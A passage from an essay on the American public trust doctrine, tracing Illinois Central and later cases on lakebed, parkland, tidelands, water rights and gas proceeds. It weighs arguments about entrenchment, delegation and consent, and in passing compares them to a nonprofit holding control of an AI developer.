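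The state has even more freedom in its choice of means. Kearney and Merrill stress that Field wanted merchant ships to have access to the harbour at competitive prices, not to keep the lakebed in its natural condition. By the time the litigation ended in 1902, the federal courts had approved all the landfill and piers the railroad had already built. The doctrine began as a rule about who controls the lakebed, and it allowed a good deal of construction.

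The purpose is harder to define. Field listed navigation, trade and fishing, and in 1971 the California Supreme Court added the preservation of tidelands in their natural state. *The Public Trust Doctrine Fifty Years After Sax* (Blumm and Schwartz, 2021) describes this and many other expansions. The change may well have been an improvement, and Kearney and Merrill think that Chicago's lakefront is probably now best used as an open park. But it shows that a trustee can keep an asset for ever while the purpose it is held for changes.

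If the state released itself from the obligation, it would still hold the asset, but without the limits on its use. Field wrote that the state cannot abdicate its trust, and although he was discussing a transfer to a private company, declaring the trust over would seem to be an abdication too. Like the aunt, the state cannot release itself, because a trust that the trustee could end at will would bind the trustee only for as long as it wanted to be bound.

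But the state differs from the aunt because its legislature both manages the trust and is elected to speak for the beneficiaries. When the legislature votes to sell a harbour or end a trust, it can claim that the public has consented through its representatives. A defender of the doctrine has to explain why this consent is not enough.

The defender must also identify a law that the legislature cannot change, since otherwise the legislature could repeal the doctrine by statute. Field did not say where that law came from. Chase argues in *The Illinois Central Public Trust Doctrine and Federal Common Law* (2010) that it is law made by federal judges and therefore binds every state, although the Supreme Court wrote in 1926 that the *Illinois Central* decision was necessarily a statement of Illinois law. Whatever the rule's source, four main arguments support it, and they justify different limits.

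### Later legislatures must stay free

The reserved powers doctrine is an American constitutional rule that a legislature cannot contract away the essential governing powers of later legislatures. A classic example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880). In February 1867, under the provisional government that followed the Civil War, Mississippi's legislature chartered a lottery company that became known as the Mississippi Agricultural, Educational, and Manufacturing Aid Society. The company paid $5,000 for the use of a university and promised $1,000 a year plus half a percent of its ticket receipts in exchange for the right to operate for twenty-five years.

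The next year, a convention drew up a new state constitution that banned all lotteries, including those the state had already authorised, and the voters ratified it in 1869. The attorney general went to court in 1874 to close the company down. The state admitted that the company had complied with every term of its charter.

The company still lost. Chief Justice Morrison Waite accepted that a charter can contain a contract and that the US Constitution protects such contracts. But he held that Mississippi had no power to make this one, because "no legislature can bargain away the public health or the public morals". These matters need continuing supervision, and officials must be free to respond as circumstances change. The company had only a permit, which the state could withdraw whether or not the company had paid for it. Field's line about not selling "the discretion of its successors" follows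 a sentence of Waite's almost word for word.

Waite wrote that the Constitution protects contracts about property but not contracts about government. A deed to a thousand acres of lakebed looks like a contract about property, so Field had to show that it was really about government. He argued that whoever controls the bed of a harbour controls the water above it, and that the use of a great harbour affects the whole public. He concluded that the state's trust "is governmental and cannot be alienated".

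The legal scholar Douglas Grant bases his account of the case on this argument. Chase reports that Grant grounds the public trust doctrine in the Constitution's protection of contracts and in the reserved powers doctrine. On this account, Field invoked the trust to explain why the Constitution did not protect the railroad's contract. This fits the opinion well, because it explains why Field compared the harbour with the police powers and the Ohio county seat, and why he so often wrote "revocable" when "void" would have been simpler.

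Under this argument, a legislature may hand over a harbour, but it cannot stop a later legislature from taking it back. Ordinary land sales remain binding, and so do some bargains about public powers. Waite noted that a state can sell a company an exemption from tax, but that selling its whole power of taxation would be "substantially abdication". Field later drew a similar line between granting parcels of a lakebed and granting an entire harbour.

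But nearly every important decision limits later legislatures. If a state sells a forest or borrows for a canal, later legislatures have less land or more debt, and nobody thinks they can cancel the deal for that reason alone. Shiras would add that Illinois kept its power to regulate the harbour and could have bought it back. The argument from flexibility works only if some losses of control are much worse than others, and a court can't identify those losses from the need for flexibility alone.

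### Can a rule against binding successors protect a permanent purpose?

Entrenchment is an attempt by present decision-makers to stop their successors from reversing a decision. The grant of 1869 would have done this by putting the harbour out of later legislatures' control. But a permanent public trust also binds later legislatures. If no legislature may bind the next one's decisions about the harbour, it is hard to see how any legislature could require all later ones to keep it as a port.

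*Stone* contains both kinds of restraint. The constitution that released Mississippi from its bargain with the lottery company also provided that the legislature "shall never authorize any lottery", which bound every later legislature. The two are consistent because the ban came from a constitution that the voters had ratified and could amend. In 1992 Mississippi's voters removed the ban from a later constitution, and the state now runs a lottery.

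Field's rule has a similar defence. It denies every legislature the power to sell the harbour, so none has less power than the one before. Each still has the harbour and can decide anew how to use it, whereas an irrevocable sale would have taken away most of later legislatures' options.

This is a good reason to keep the asset, but it does little to protect the asset's purpose. If the rule exists so that each generation is free to decide, then each generation should also be free to make the harbour serve some other public need. The rule therefore preserves public control, but it preserves the purpose only while those in control agree with it.

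Someone who wants the purpose itself to last needs a different argument, such as the one Calabresi and Melamed call "self paternalism". Their examples are Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song, and people who adopt a bill of rights to protect themselves from passing temptations. Such a commitment is valuable because the person who makes it cannot easily escape it. But Ulysses bound only himself, whereas a legislature or an AI developer's founding board that fixes a purpose forever is mostly binding other people.

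### A delegate cannot pass on the job

In section 141 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke wrote that a legislature cannot transfer its power of making laws to anyone else, because it holds that power only by delegation from the people. The people have agreed to obey laws made by certain persons in a certain way, but have not authorised those persons to appoint other lawmakers. In the same way, a patient who agrees to an operation by one surgeon has not agreed to an operation by whoever buys the surgeon's practice. Locke's argument does not depend on the needs of later legislatures.

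American judges have used similar language. In *Stone*, Waite called the power of governing "a trust committed by the people to the government", and said the government cannot grant away any part of it.

Locke's argument produces a stronger disability than the reserved powers doctrine does. A delegate's unauthorized act has no legal effect, so the transfer fails at once, without a repeal. If Locke's argument applies to the Lake Front Act, the grant was void from the start.

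Under this argument, a legislature could still sell land that carries no power to govern, or hire people to carry out its laws. The people themselves could also make a transfer that their legislature could not, perhaps through a constitutional amendment, because Locke left the choice of lawmakers to them. Waite was stricter, and wrote that even "the people themselves" cannot bargain away public health or morals.

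But Locke was writing about the power to make laws, which is different from owning a lakebed. The railroad could not have taxed or imprisoned anyone, and the legislature could still have limited its charges. Field replied, in effect, that the Act turned a railway company into one that would "manage and practically control the harbor of Chicago" for its own profit. That describes the danger reasonably well, but the owner of a town's only bridge also has practical control over something people need, and states have often allowed private toll bridges and regulated their prices. Locke's argument doesn't distinguish the harbour from the bridge unless owning the harbour amounts to governing, which still has to be shown.

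Taken literally, the argument would also rule out much of modern government, since legislatures regularly let agencies write detailed rules with the force of law. Defenders point out that a legislature can overrule or abolish an agency. That reply is sensible, but it relies on the previous argument, about the freedom of later legislatures.

### Some of the beneficiaries cannot consent

A private trust can end early if all its beneficiaries are adults and agree to end it. In the English case *Saunders v. Vautier* (1841), a man had left East India stock in trust for Daniel Vautier. The trustees were to let the income build up and hand everything over when Vautier turned twenty-five. He asked for it at twenty-one, and the court let him have it because he was an adult and the whole fund was for his benefit.

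English courts apply the same rule to trusts with several beneficiaries, who can end the trust if they all agree, are all adults with the mental capacity to decide, and are together entitled to all of the property. One refusal, or one beneficiary too young to agree, prevents this. American courts are generally stricter and may keep a trust going against the wishes of every beneficiary if ending it would defeat an important purpose of the person who set it up.

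A state's public always includes children. Blumm and Schwartz also describe courts that have come to see the doctrine as a way to protect resources for future generations. If the beneficiaries include people who do not exist yet, the public can never give the unanimous consent that *Saunders* requires. Even a referendum that every living adult supported would not be enough.

This argument bears most directly on release, because it explains why the trustee's obligation continues even when everyone who can speak wants it to end. It is much less useful against a sale. Like a private trustee, a state could sell a lakebed at its full value and hold the proceeds for the same public. Its obligation would continue, with the money replacing the lakebed. Field did not allow this for a whole harbour, so the lack of consent cannot fully explain his rule.

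The argument may also prove too much, because future residents of Illinois never agreed to the state's debts, canals or constitution either, and a government that needed their consent could do almost nothing. Even private trust law does not give the unborn a permanent veto. Since 1958, a statute has let English courts approve changes to a trust on behalf of children and unborn beneficiaries, normally only if the change benefits them. If a court can consent for people who do not exist yet, perhaps a legislature can too.

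A defender could answer that a judge who approves a change has nothing to gain from it. A legislature that sells a harbour can spend the money at once, and most of its members will have left office before anyone misses the harbour. That conflict of interest is a good reason to distrust the legislature's consent. But refusing to sell can also harm future people, as a long delay in building the outer harbour would have done.

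### Organised groups beat everyone else

Sax (1970), in *The Public Trust Doctrine in Natural Resource Law*, had a more immediate reason to distrust legislatures and officials. While he was writing, citizens began several dozen lawsuits over national forests, offshore oil leases, airport extensions and new highways, all against public bodies that were supposed to protect them. Sax argued that the general public is often poorly organised in such disputes and faces well-organised groups that know exactly what they want. He concluded that courts should be sceptical when a government takes a resource open to everyone and reserves it for narrower uses.

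For example, suppose a grant in 1870 was worth $1 million to one company and cost each of Illinois's about two and a half million residents a dollar. The public would lose two and a half times as much as the company gained. But the company would have reason to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on lobbying, and no resident would travel to the state capital to save a dollar. The residents could pool their money to oppose the grant, but each would be better off letting the others pay.

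Calabresi and Melamed use the same problem to justify some inalienability rules. In one example, a man wants to sell his land to a polluter. His neighbours would pay him not to, but there are too many of them to organise a payment. If the harm to them clearly exceeds what the polluter would gain, the simplest solution may be to forbid the sale.

Sax's argument counts against grants that benefit a few people at the expense of many who hardly notice, but not against an open sale at a fair price. Chase reports that the legal scholar Richard Epstein reads *Illinois Central* in roughly this way. When the state transfers public property for too little, some citizens gain disproportionately at the expense of others, which Epstein thinks violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. On this reading, Field's rule is too broad, because it would stop a legislature from selling the whole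 harbour even at a fair price.

Kearney and Merrill doubt that the doctrine's most famous case supports Sax's argument, because many of the votes had honest reasons behind them. They do find further signs of corruption in 1873. The company fought a second proposal for a formal inquiry, and a representative named Merritt alleged that newspapers had taken hush money and that some legislators had received as much as $20,000. But they deny that one corrupt grant makes every proposal to privatise a natural resource suspect. They suggest that an administrative agency with rules suited to each body of water might do better than a flat ban, though this would require more trust in government than Sax had.

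Organised groups can use the doctrine too. Kearney and Merrill describe how the wealthy residents of Terrace Row, on Michigan Avenue, sometimes invoked a public trust when they tried to stop the railroad from filling in more of the lake in front of their houses. Others in the debate were often sarcastic about arguments for putting the park first, and suspected the residents of protecting their own views of the lake. Calabresi and Melamed give a similar warning about suburban zoning rules that preserve open space. Supporters may say the rules will benefit the poor, but the rules also make suburban housing more expensive and may mainly benefit the people who already live there.

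Sax's argument is strongest when the public cannot undo its loss. Organised groups often obtain favourable laws, which a later legislature can usually repeal. But a group that obtains a protected grant of property has to win only once. Illinois repealed the Lake Front Act after four years, and without Field's rule the repeal would have come too late. This is a good reason to let a later legislature revoke a grant, whatever the motives of the legislators who made it, but it applies equally to Georgia's corrupt land sale, which the Supreme Court refused to let the state undo in 1810. A court therefore still needs a reason specific to Chicago's harbour to treat it differently.

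## Which transfers have later courts allowed, and which have they struck down?

Field allowed two exceptions, for parcels that help the public use the water and for parcels whose loss does no substantial harm, but he gave later judges no way to measure either. Illinois courts began working out how to apply them within six years, in two disputes over other parts of the Chicago lakefront.

In 1889 the legislature let the commissioners of Lincoln Park extend Lake Shore Drive over shallow water, from Oak Street to Ohio Street. They could pay for the road by selling the lakebed between the old shoreline and the new drive. The attorney general objected and lost in *People ex rel. Moloney v. Kirk* (1896). The Illinois Supreme Court reasoned that the Act's main purpose was to build a public road, that people could still sail and fish on the lake, and that later legislatures would keep their powers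 over the area.

Two years later, the Illinois Central wanted to fill 4.48 acres of the lake for an engine house and claimed that its charter allowed this. The same court ruled against it because the fill would serve only the company's private use. The plot was less than half a percent of the size of the 1869 grant, but its small size did not make the fill lawful. The judges worried that a company could take "parcel after parcel" in this way.

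### A steelworks at a hundred dollars an acre

In 1963 the Illinois legislature voted to sell 194.6 acres of lakebed to the United States Steel Corporation for $19,460, or $100 an acre. The company planned to fill the site and expand its South Works plant in Chicago. In the Act, the legislature declared that the sale would aid commerce, would not harm the public's interest in the remaining waters, and would turn "useless and unproductive submerged land" into an important commercial development. These phrases closely follow Field's exceptions, and the drafters presumably consulted his opinion.

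The company did not try to pay until 1973. The state returned the money, and the attorney general, William Scott, asked the courts to declare the Act void. They did, and the Illinois Supreme Court's *People Ex Rel. Scott v. Chicago Park Dist* (1976) became the main modern authority in the state. Chief Justice Ward wrote that courts should consider a legislature's stated purpose, but that a "self-serving recitation" does not settle the matter. He found the promised jobs and growth "too indirect, intangible and elusive" to count as a public purpose, because almost any landfill would create some employment. The site was also next to a public beach, and filling it would permanently remove the water from public use.

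Ward was stricter than Field because he required a direct public purpose. Field's exception for harmless losses did not require the buyer to have any public purpose. By Ward's count, the court had upheld only one grant of lakebed to private owners, which paid for Lake Shore Drive. It had also approved a water filtration plant and an exhibition hall.

Three justices dissented. Justice Underwood pointed out that South Works was the largest steel plant in Illinois and might not stay competitive without more room. He added that the new land would not disrupt ships entering Calumet Harbor, because there was already a breakwater to the south. He also defended the price. Estimates in the case put the cost of enclosing and filling the site at $107,000 to $162,000 an acre, and the assessed value of the finished land at $28,300 to $180,000 an acre. The company was mostly buying permission to make land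 at its own expense, so the $100 price was less generous to it than it seemed.

Underwood was probably right about the price, but a higher one would not have saved the sale under Ward's reasoning. They disagreed more about who should decide. Underwood thought the legislature had weighed the arguments in 1963 and had not made a clear error. Shiras had said much the same in 1892, and much the same objection applies. If courts accept the legislature's own statement of its purpose as sufficient, any legislature can avoid the limit by wording that statement suitably.

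Underwood also worried about older grants, because Illinois had conveyed lakebed to other steel companies without any challenge. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes an earlier grant to a company that had illegally filled part of the lake. In 1909 the legislature granted the company 234 acres, which was more than enough to cover the illegal fill and more than the grant to U.S. Steel. The attorney general assured the governor that the 1909 grant did not violate the public trust. The rule in the court opinions was therefore much stricter than the practice on the lakefront, where a transfer not challenged in court could stand for decades.

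### A university and a museum

Loyola University was a more sympathetic recipient than a steel company. In 1988 it decided to enlarge its lakeside campus in Chicago, and the legislature granted it about 18.5 acres of lakebed to fill. The public would have unrestricted use of about 2.1 acres of paths and lawns around the edge. Loyola would build a running track and sports fields in the middle, repair the neighbouring public beach, and protect the shore from erosion. The city's park district agreed, and the US Army Corps of Engineers issued a permit after finding that the project would not harm the environment.

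An environmental group, the Lake Michigan Federation, sued and won. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Lake Mich. Fed. v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (1990), Judge Aspen drew three principles from the Illinois cases:

- Courts should be critical when a state tries to surrender valuable public resources to a private party.
- A grant violates the trust if its primary purpose is to benefit a private interest.
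- Any attempt by the state to give up its power over a public resource is invalid.

Aspen thought the project failed on every count. Loyola had asked for the land to enlarge its campus, and the benefits to the public were incidental.

Loyola replied that the state had kept control through conditions in the grant. The university could not put up buildings or car parks on the new land, or unreasonably deny access to the public. If it transferred the land to anyone other than a nonprofit educational institution, the state could take it back. Aspen doubted that these conditions would hold, because a later legislature could lift them or the state could choose not to enforce them. Even if they held, Loyola would decide who came in, whereas nobody needed its permission to use the lake.

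This argument about conditions is good, because a safeguard that depends on the grantor's continued interest is weak if the grantor has already shown that it is willing to give the property away. Aspen was less convincing on what the public would gain. He wrote that the public was "actually gaining nothing", because it already had access to the water where the paths would go. That access was useful to people with boats. But Loyola owned the existing shore and did not have to let anyone onto it, so the new paths would have opened the lakefront there to walkers.

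Aspen refused to make an exception for a respected nonprofit. He wrote that the trust forbids such a transfer "no matter how reputable and highly motivated that private party may be". He was also not persuaded by the example of Northwestern University, which had extended its campus into the lake in the early 1960s. Nobody had sued Northwestern, and he said that one party's success in escaping the law does not entitle another to break it.

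Loyola abandoned the project in July 1990, citing the cost and delay of an appeal. Aspen did not believe this explanation and urged the university to appeal, but it didn't. No higher court therefore reviewed Aspen's three principles, and a federal trial judge's reading of Illinois law does not bind the Illinois courts. The third principle is also too broad as worded, because Field had accepted that a state can permanently give up some parcels.

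Twenty-five years later, the same court had to decide whether a lease could avoid the problem. The film director George Lucas wanted to build a museum of "narrative art" on parking lots south of Soldier Field, Chicago's football stadium. The site was in a public park on former lakebed, most of which the city had filled in the 1920s. Friends of the Parks sued in 2014. Medill, Northwestern's journalism school, reported that in March 2015 Judge Darrah let three of the group's four claims proceed. According to NRPA's *Public Trust Challenge to Private Park Museum*, the main difficulty was that a local body such as a park district cannot hand over trust land without specific permission from the state.

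The legislature responded within weeks by passing a law that let cities and park districts lease parkland to museums, including parkland on former lakebed. In October 2015 the park district gave the museum a 99-year lease on the site for $10. The museum could renew twice, for 99 years each time, for a possible total of 297 years. During the lease the museum would own the building and the park district would still own the land.

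In *Friends of the Parks et al v. Chicago Park District et al*, the city argued that the public trust doctrine applied only if the state gave up its title entirely. Judge Darrah of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois disagreed in February 2016, because Justice Field had written about control as well as title. Field had also treated the railroad's power to lease the harbour as nearly equal to a power to sell it. Darrah contrasted the museum with the Soldier Field stadium. In 2003 the Illinois Supreme Court had approved an agreement that let the Chicago Bears use the stadium, because the park district continued to own and control it.

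Darrah decided only that Friends of the Parks had a plausible enough case to continue. At this stage he had to assume that its allegations were true, and he did not rule that the lease was illegal. The possibility of a long lawsuit was enough to end the plan, because Lucas could build the museum elsewhere. He gave up on Chicago in June 2016, and the museum went to Los Angeles. No court ever decided whether a museum open to the public would have justified giving up some parking lots.

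### Replacing one public use with another

Illinois courts have been much more willing to allow transfers that keep the land in public hands. In 1869, the year of the Lake Front Act, the legislature created a board to buy land on the South Side of Chicago for a park that would be "free to all persons forever". Part of that land became the 371-acre Washington Park. A century later, the park district planned to transfer 3.839 acres of the park to the Public Building Commission, a public body, which would build a school for about 1,500 pupils on most of the site and a gymnasium and recreational facilities on the rest.

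Local residents sued, and the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against them in *Paepcke v. Public Building Commission* (1970). It agreed that the state held the park in trust for the public, but it did not read "forever" as a promise that the land would always be a park. The court reasoned that later legislatures could not respond to new needs if an earlier one could fix the use of public land permanently. It quoted Sax, who strongly supported the doctrine but had written that it "hardly seems sensible" to freeze future policy in this way.

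The residents had a narrower argument too. They said the legislature should at least have to name the park, and show that it knew it was replacing an existing public use. Courts in Massachusetts had required this. The Illinois court did not, and found that general laws about school building gave enough authority. It also recommended five conditions, which it took from two Wisconsin cases, as a guide for future changes of use:

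- Public bodies will control the area.
- The area will serve public purposes and be open to the public.
- The lost area is small compared with the whole.
- The change does not destroy or greatly impair any of the original public uses.
- The disappointment of people who wanted the old use is negligible compared with the convenience to people who will use the new one.

One of the Wisconsin cases, *State v. Public Service Commission* (1957), shows that these conditions can apply to a lake as well as dry land. The court allowed Madison to fill part of Lake Wingra to improve a park. The legislature had authorised this particular project, subject to approval by a state commission.

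The court ended *Paepcke* by stating that conflicts over how to use parks are for the legislature to resolve. Six years later it refused to accept the legislature's judgment about U.S. Steel. The recipient explains much of the difference, because a school board answers to the public in a way that a steel company does not. The kind of land also matters. Midpage's summary of a later lawsuit over the Obama Presidential Center treats *Paepcke* as the standard for parkland that was never under water, and lists other cases for former lakebed.

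### When the buyer takes the trust along with the land

The Illinois judges decided whether a transfer could go ahead. In California, the buyer sometimes gets the land but must respect the public's rights over it, much as Hale described in the seventeenth century.

In the 1870s a state board, acting under an 1870 law, auctioned 22,299 acres of tidelands around San Francisco Bay, including all of Berkeley's waterfront, about two and a half miles long. In 1915, in a dispute between two private parties over less than two acres, the California Supreme Court said that buyers under that law owned their land free of any public trust. Two owners later relied on that ruling to claim full title to 79 acres in Berkeley, nearly all of which had been filled by then.

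The California Supreme Court's *City of Berkeley v. Superior Court* (1980) overruled the 1915 decision by four votes to three. Justice Mosk applied the California courts' rule for such grants, under which a court must not read a statute as ending the public's rights if any other reading is reasonably possible. The 1870 law did not describe any specific harbour works, and official reports on the programme discussed the money it would raise, not navigation. Mosk therefore concluded that the buyers owned the soil subject to the trust. He added, citing *Illinois Central*, that the legislature could not have freed such a vast area from the trust anyway.

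This left some of California's waterfront property unaffected. In an earlier programme, the state had fixed a waterfront line for San Francisco and sold the lots behind it for buyers to fill. Much of the city's downtown business district stands on those lots, which are free of the trust because the state sold them as part of building a harbour.

Mosk still had to decide what to do about a century of building on the land sold under the 1870 law. Applying the trust to every acre would have hurt owners who had invested in reliance on the old ruling, while applying it only to future sales would have achieved nothing, because the sales were long over. He kept the trust on land that was still under water or subject to the tides and freed filled land from it, even if nobody had built there. About 65 percent of the acreage the board had sold was still tideland, so the public recovered its rights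 over most of it.

The line is crude, as Mosk admitted. Some of the filled land would have been useful to the public, and some owners had filled their plots before 1915, so they could not have relied on a decision from that year. He accepted these flaws to avoid a separate trial for every plot. But the result is odd for an obligation that a legislature supposedly cannot end, because owners escaped the trust if they had filled their plots early but not if they had left the water alone. Owners could not easily exploit this afterwards, because filling the bay now required permits that were hard to get.

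Mosk also said that the ruling took nobody's title away, so the state owed no compensation. That is formally correct, but an owner who had expected to fill and build on a plot of shallow water lost most of its value. Justice Clark argued in dissent that the state, the courts and the owners had all treated the land as free of the trust for a hundred years. He thought the bay's many docks and harbours showed that the sales had served the trust's purposes of helping commerce and navigation.

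### Mono Lake and the duty to keep checking

Mono Lake, near Yosemite National Park, is a salt lake that supports enormous numbers of shrimp and birds. It gets most of its water from five mountain streams. In 1940 Los Angeles asked for almost all the water in four of them. State officials knew that this would lower the lake, but they thought they had to approve the request because a statute made domestic use the highest use of water. They wrote that "there is apparently nothing that this office can do to prevent it".

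By October 1979 the lake's surface had fallen 43 feet and its area had shrunk from 85 square miles to about 60. One of its two main islands had become a peninsula, and coyotes could walk to the gull nests there. The city predicted that the lake would settle at about 38 square miles. The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, feared that it might dry up, and sued with others to stop the diversions.

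In the California Supreme Court case *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983), the plaintiffs argued that the public trust came before all rights to divert water and limited them, which implied that much of California was using its water unlawfully. Los Angeles argued that the state's system of water permits had absorbed the trust, so that a permit gave it a permanent right to the water whatever happened to the lake. Justice Broussard rejected both arguments and gave the state three instructions.

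The state must keep supervising its navigable waters, so nobody can acquire a vested right to take water in a way that harms the trust, meaning a right the state cannot later withdraw. The state may still permit a harmful diversion, because California's population and economy depend on moving vast amounts of water to distant places. Before it does so, it must consider the effect on the trust and avoid harm where feasible. It must also be willing to reconsider the decision, even if it considered the trust properly the first time. Broussard wrote that the state "is not confined by past allocation decisions" that turn out to be mistaken or no longer meet current needs.

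The Attorney General of California wanted a simpler rule, under which any public use of the water would count as a trust use. Broussard rejected it because a trust for every public purpose would not limit the state. The court allowed the city to take water, but classed this as a necessary harm because supplying a city, though a public purpose, is not one of the purposes for which the state holds Mono Lake in trust.

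Allowing the harm is less of a retreat from *Illinois Central* than it appears, because of the kind of right that Los Angeles received. Field objected to a grant that later legislatures could not undo. Under Broussard's rule, the state can always revise a water permit, and it can return water to a stream much more easily than it can remove a steelworks from a lake. In *Balancing the basin*, the lawyer Escobar (2025) describes the case as turning water rights into conditional privileges.

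The rule's weakness is that it mostly regulates how officials decide. Broussard ordered a reconsideration of Los Angeles's diversion because no responsible body had ever weighed the city's needs against the damage to the lake. He did not order the city to leave any water in the streams. An agency that weighed the needs and the damage carefully and then approved the same diversion might have satisfied the trust.

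At Mono Lake, the reconsideration changed the outcome. The state's water board began to revise the city's licences to protect minimum stream flows and a minimum lake level. In 1994 it set a target level of roughly 6,392 feet above sea level, nearly twenty feet higher than the lake had been in 1979. Besides the public trust, *Mono Basin EIR Appendix R. Legal History* (1993) lists laws that protect fish and the state constitution's requirement that people use water reasonably as reasons for the revision. The lake has recovered slowly and was still well below the target in 2025.

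### Pennsylvania follows the money

Sometimes a trustee may properly sell an asset, and the dispute is about how the money is used. In 1971 Pennsylvania's voters added a section to the state constitution that makes the state the trustee of its public natural resources for all the people, "including generations yet to come". The state later leased large areas of public forest for natural gas drilling. For decades, income from such leases had gone into a state fund reserved for conservation and similar uses, but starting in 2009 the legislature moved hundreds of millions of dollars out of the fund to help balance the general budget.

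The Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled against the state in *Pennsylvania Environmental Defense Foundation v. Commonwealth* (2017). Gas under a public forest belongs to the trust, and companies pay royalties for the gas they extract. The court reasoned that these royalties are proceeds from selling trust property and therefore remain part of the trust. The state may spend them only on conserving and maintaining public natural resources.

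The drilling companies had also paid rent and large bonuses for signing leases. These payments are harder to classify because they do not depend on how much gas is extracted. A lower court allowed the state to treat part of this money as ordinary income, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2021. It reasoned that present and future generations are equal beneficiaries, so people alive now have no special claim to the income. In 2022, however, the court let the legislature spend the money on running the department that manages the state's parks and forests, because that department's work is conservation.

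The 2022 ruling leaves a gap because, if trust money pays the department's staff, the legislature can cut the department's tax funding and spend the savings on something else. Conservation may then be no better funded than before, even though the trust money goes to a proper purpose. A rule about proceeds works best when someone can also hold the trustee to its earlier level of spending, and these rulings do not clearly provide for that.

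Pennsylvania's rule protects the value of the trust property more than the property itself. Field would not have let Illinois sell Chicago's harbour even at full price, but Pennsylvania may sell its gas as long as it keeps the money in trust. The distinction would matter to a nonprofit that sold its control of an AI developer and promised to spend the proceeds on its mission. The Pennsylvania rulings would support holding it to that promise but would not show that the sale was wrong. They also depend on the wording of one state's constitution, and courts elsewhere need not follow them.

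### Five questions that courts ask

No court has combined these decisions into a single test, but judges in different states have asked much the same questions:

- Does the transfer serve the trust's own purpose? A general public benefit, such as jobs or tax revenue, is not enough for a transfer of land.
- Who gains? Courts look for the main beneficiary, and they do not take the legislature's word for who that is.
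- How much control remains with the public? A state can keep its title and still lose control, for example through a very long lease.
- Can a later decision-maker reverse it? A permit that the state can revise is easier to defend than a landfill.
- Did the decision-maker consider the trust? If nobody did, a court may order a fresh decision even many years later.

Some of these questions matter more than others. In Illinois, a private recipient of lakebed has nearly always lost, whatever the answers to the other questions. Loyola University lost even though the legislature had expressly considered the trust before granting it the land and had attached conditions that let the state take the land back in some circumstances. Considering the trust counted for much more at Mono Lake, where the court accepted that some harm was unavoidable and that the state could revise its decision.

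Courts have more readily allowed transfers to public bodies, as in *Paepcke*. This fits the argument about the freedom of later legislatures better than the argument about people who cannot consent. A future resident who wanted to walk in Washington Park loses the same few acres whether a school or a factory stands on them. But a later legislature can close a public school and restore the park, while it would have to buy out a factory's owner first.

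## Who can enforce, change or abolish a public trust?

A legislature can rewrite most of the law that applies to it as trustee, so whether anyone can overrule it depends largely on the legal source of the public trust doctrine. American courts disagree about what that source is.

### "A statement of Illinois law"

In 1852 and 1853 New York City sold two plots of the Hudson River, off what are now 39th to 41st Streets, for a little over $11,000. Charles Appleby bought one and later acquired the other. The deeds let him fill the plots as far out as 13th Avenue, which existed there only on a map. He had filled about 500 feet when state laws of 1857 and 1871 banned solid fill beyond a line closer to the shore. The city then built piers beside his unfilled water, leased them to tenants, and dredged his plots so that the tenants' boats could moor there. In 1894 it began proceedings to take the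 plots and pay for them. It dropped the proceedings twenty years later, and Appleby's executors sued.

The deed holders won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Appleby v. City of New York* (1926). Chief Justice Taft ruled that the city had sold both the private title and the public's rights over the water, and could take them back only by paying for them. He rejected the objection that *Illinois Central* forbade such a sale. He wrote that the case's conclusion was "necessarily a statement of Illinois law", although its general principle and its exception "have been recognized the country over". New York's courts accepted the exception for grants that help to develop a harbour, and Taft thought these deeds fell within it.

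The U.S. Supreme Court repeated the remark about Illinois law in 2012, in *PPL Montana, LLC v. Montana*. Montana had demanded rent from a power company, PPL, for the riverbeds under its dams, more than a century after the first dam was built. Under federal law, a state owns a riverbed only if the river was navigable when the state joined the Union, and the Court found that at least one of the disputed stretches, at Great Falls, was not. Montana argued that losing the beds would undermine the public trust. Justice Kennedy answered that Montana had confused two rules. Federal law decides who owns the bed, but the public trust doctrine "remains a matter of state law", and its contours "do not depend upon the Constitution".

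Some supporters of the doctrine did not see this as a defeat. Legal Planet's *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects Montana's River Ownership Claims* (2012) criticised Kennedy for listing only navigation, fishing and other recreation as trust purposes, when they also include commerce and the preservation of ecosystems. If the doctrine is a matter of state law, state courts do not have to follow his list.

### A limit on every sovereign?

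Blumm and Schaffer (2015), in *The Federal Public Trust Doctrine*, reject the state-law reading. They argue that Field did not rely on any Illinois law in 1892, and that the later remarks are dicta (comments a court did not need to make to decide the case). They see the trust as an inherent limit on all governments, and connect it to the reserved powers doctrine and to the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers not given to the federal government "to the States respectively, or to the people". They also say that most state courts treat *Illinois Central* as binding federal law.

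*The Federal Public Trust Doctrine of Illinois Central* (Smith, 2021) traces how the remark spread. Kennedy quoted it in a 1997 case about an Idaho lake. In *PPL Montana*, he cited both that case and *Appleby* but left out Taft's words about recognition "the country over". Smith found no court that acknowledged the remark was dictum when citing *Appleby* on this point.

Blumm and Schaffer are right that Field's opinion is not about Illinois law in any ordinary sense. But the lack of Illinois authority does not show that Field was applying the US Constitution, because federal judges in 1892 often applied a general common law that belonged to no particular state, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 1938. The Tenth Amendment is also an odd basis for taking a power away from Illinois, since it reserves powers to the states. Even if Taft's remark about *Illinois Central* was an aside, he decided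 *Appleby* according to what New York law allowed when the city signed the deeds.

Bork, Gard and Homaechevarria (2024) take a position in between in *Public Trust and Water Rights*. They accept that the doctrine is state law but maintain that every state must keep a minimum version of it. They quote the legal scholar Robert Adler, who points out that the Supreme Court has never held that states may abandon the doctrine entirely, and that no state has managed to do so since 1892. His description of the record is fair, but it leaves open what would happen if a state tried.

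The source of the rule determines who could end the trust:

- If it is ordinary state common law, the legislature can change it by statute.
- If it is part of a state's constitution, the legislature cannot, but the voters can amend the constitution.
- If it comes from the US Constitution, neither a state's legislature nor its voters can remove it.

In 2012 a federal appeals court relied on *PPL Montana* when it let the United States take tidelands in San Diego free of California's public trust. California could not have sold the land free of the trust, but the trust did not bind the federal government.

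### Arizona's legislature tries to let go

Until 1985 Arizona had claimed the bed of only one river, the Colorado. That year the attorney general also claimed the bed of the Verde, to limit sand and gravel mining there. Landowners protested, because more than 40,000 parcels might be affected if the state owned the beds of all the rivers that were navigable when it joined the Union in 1912.

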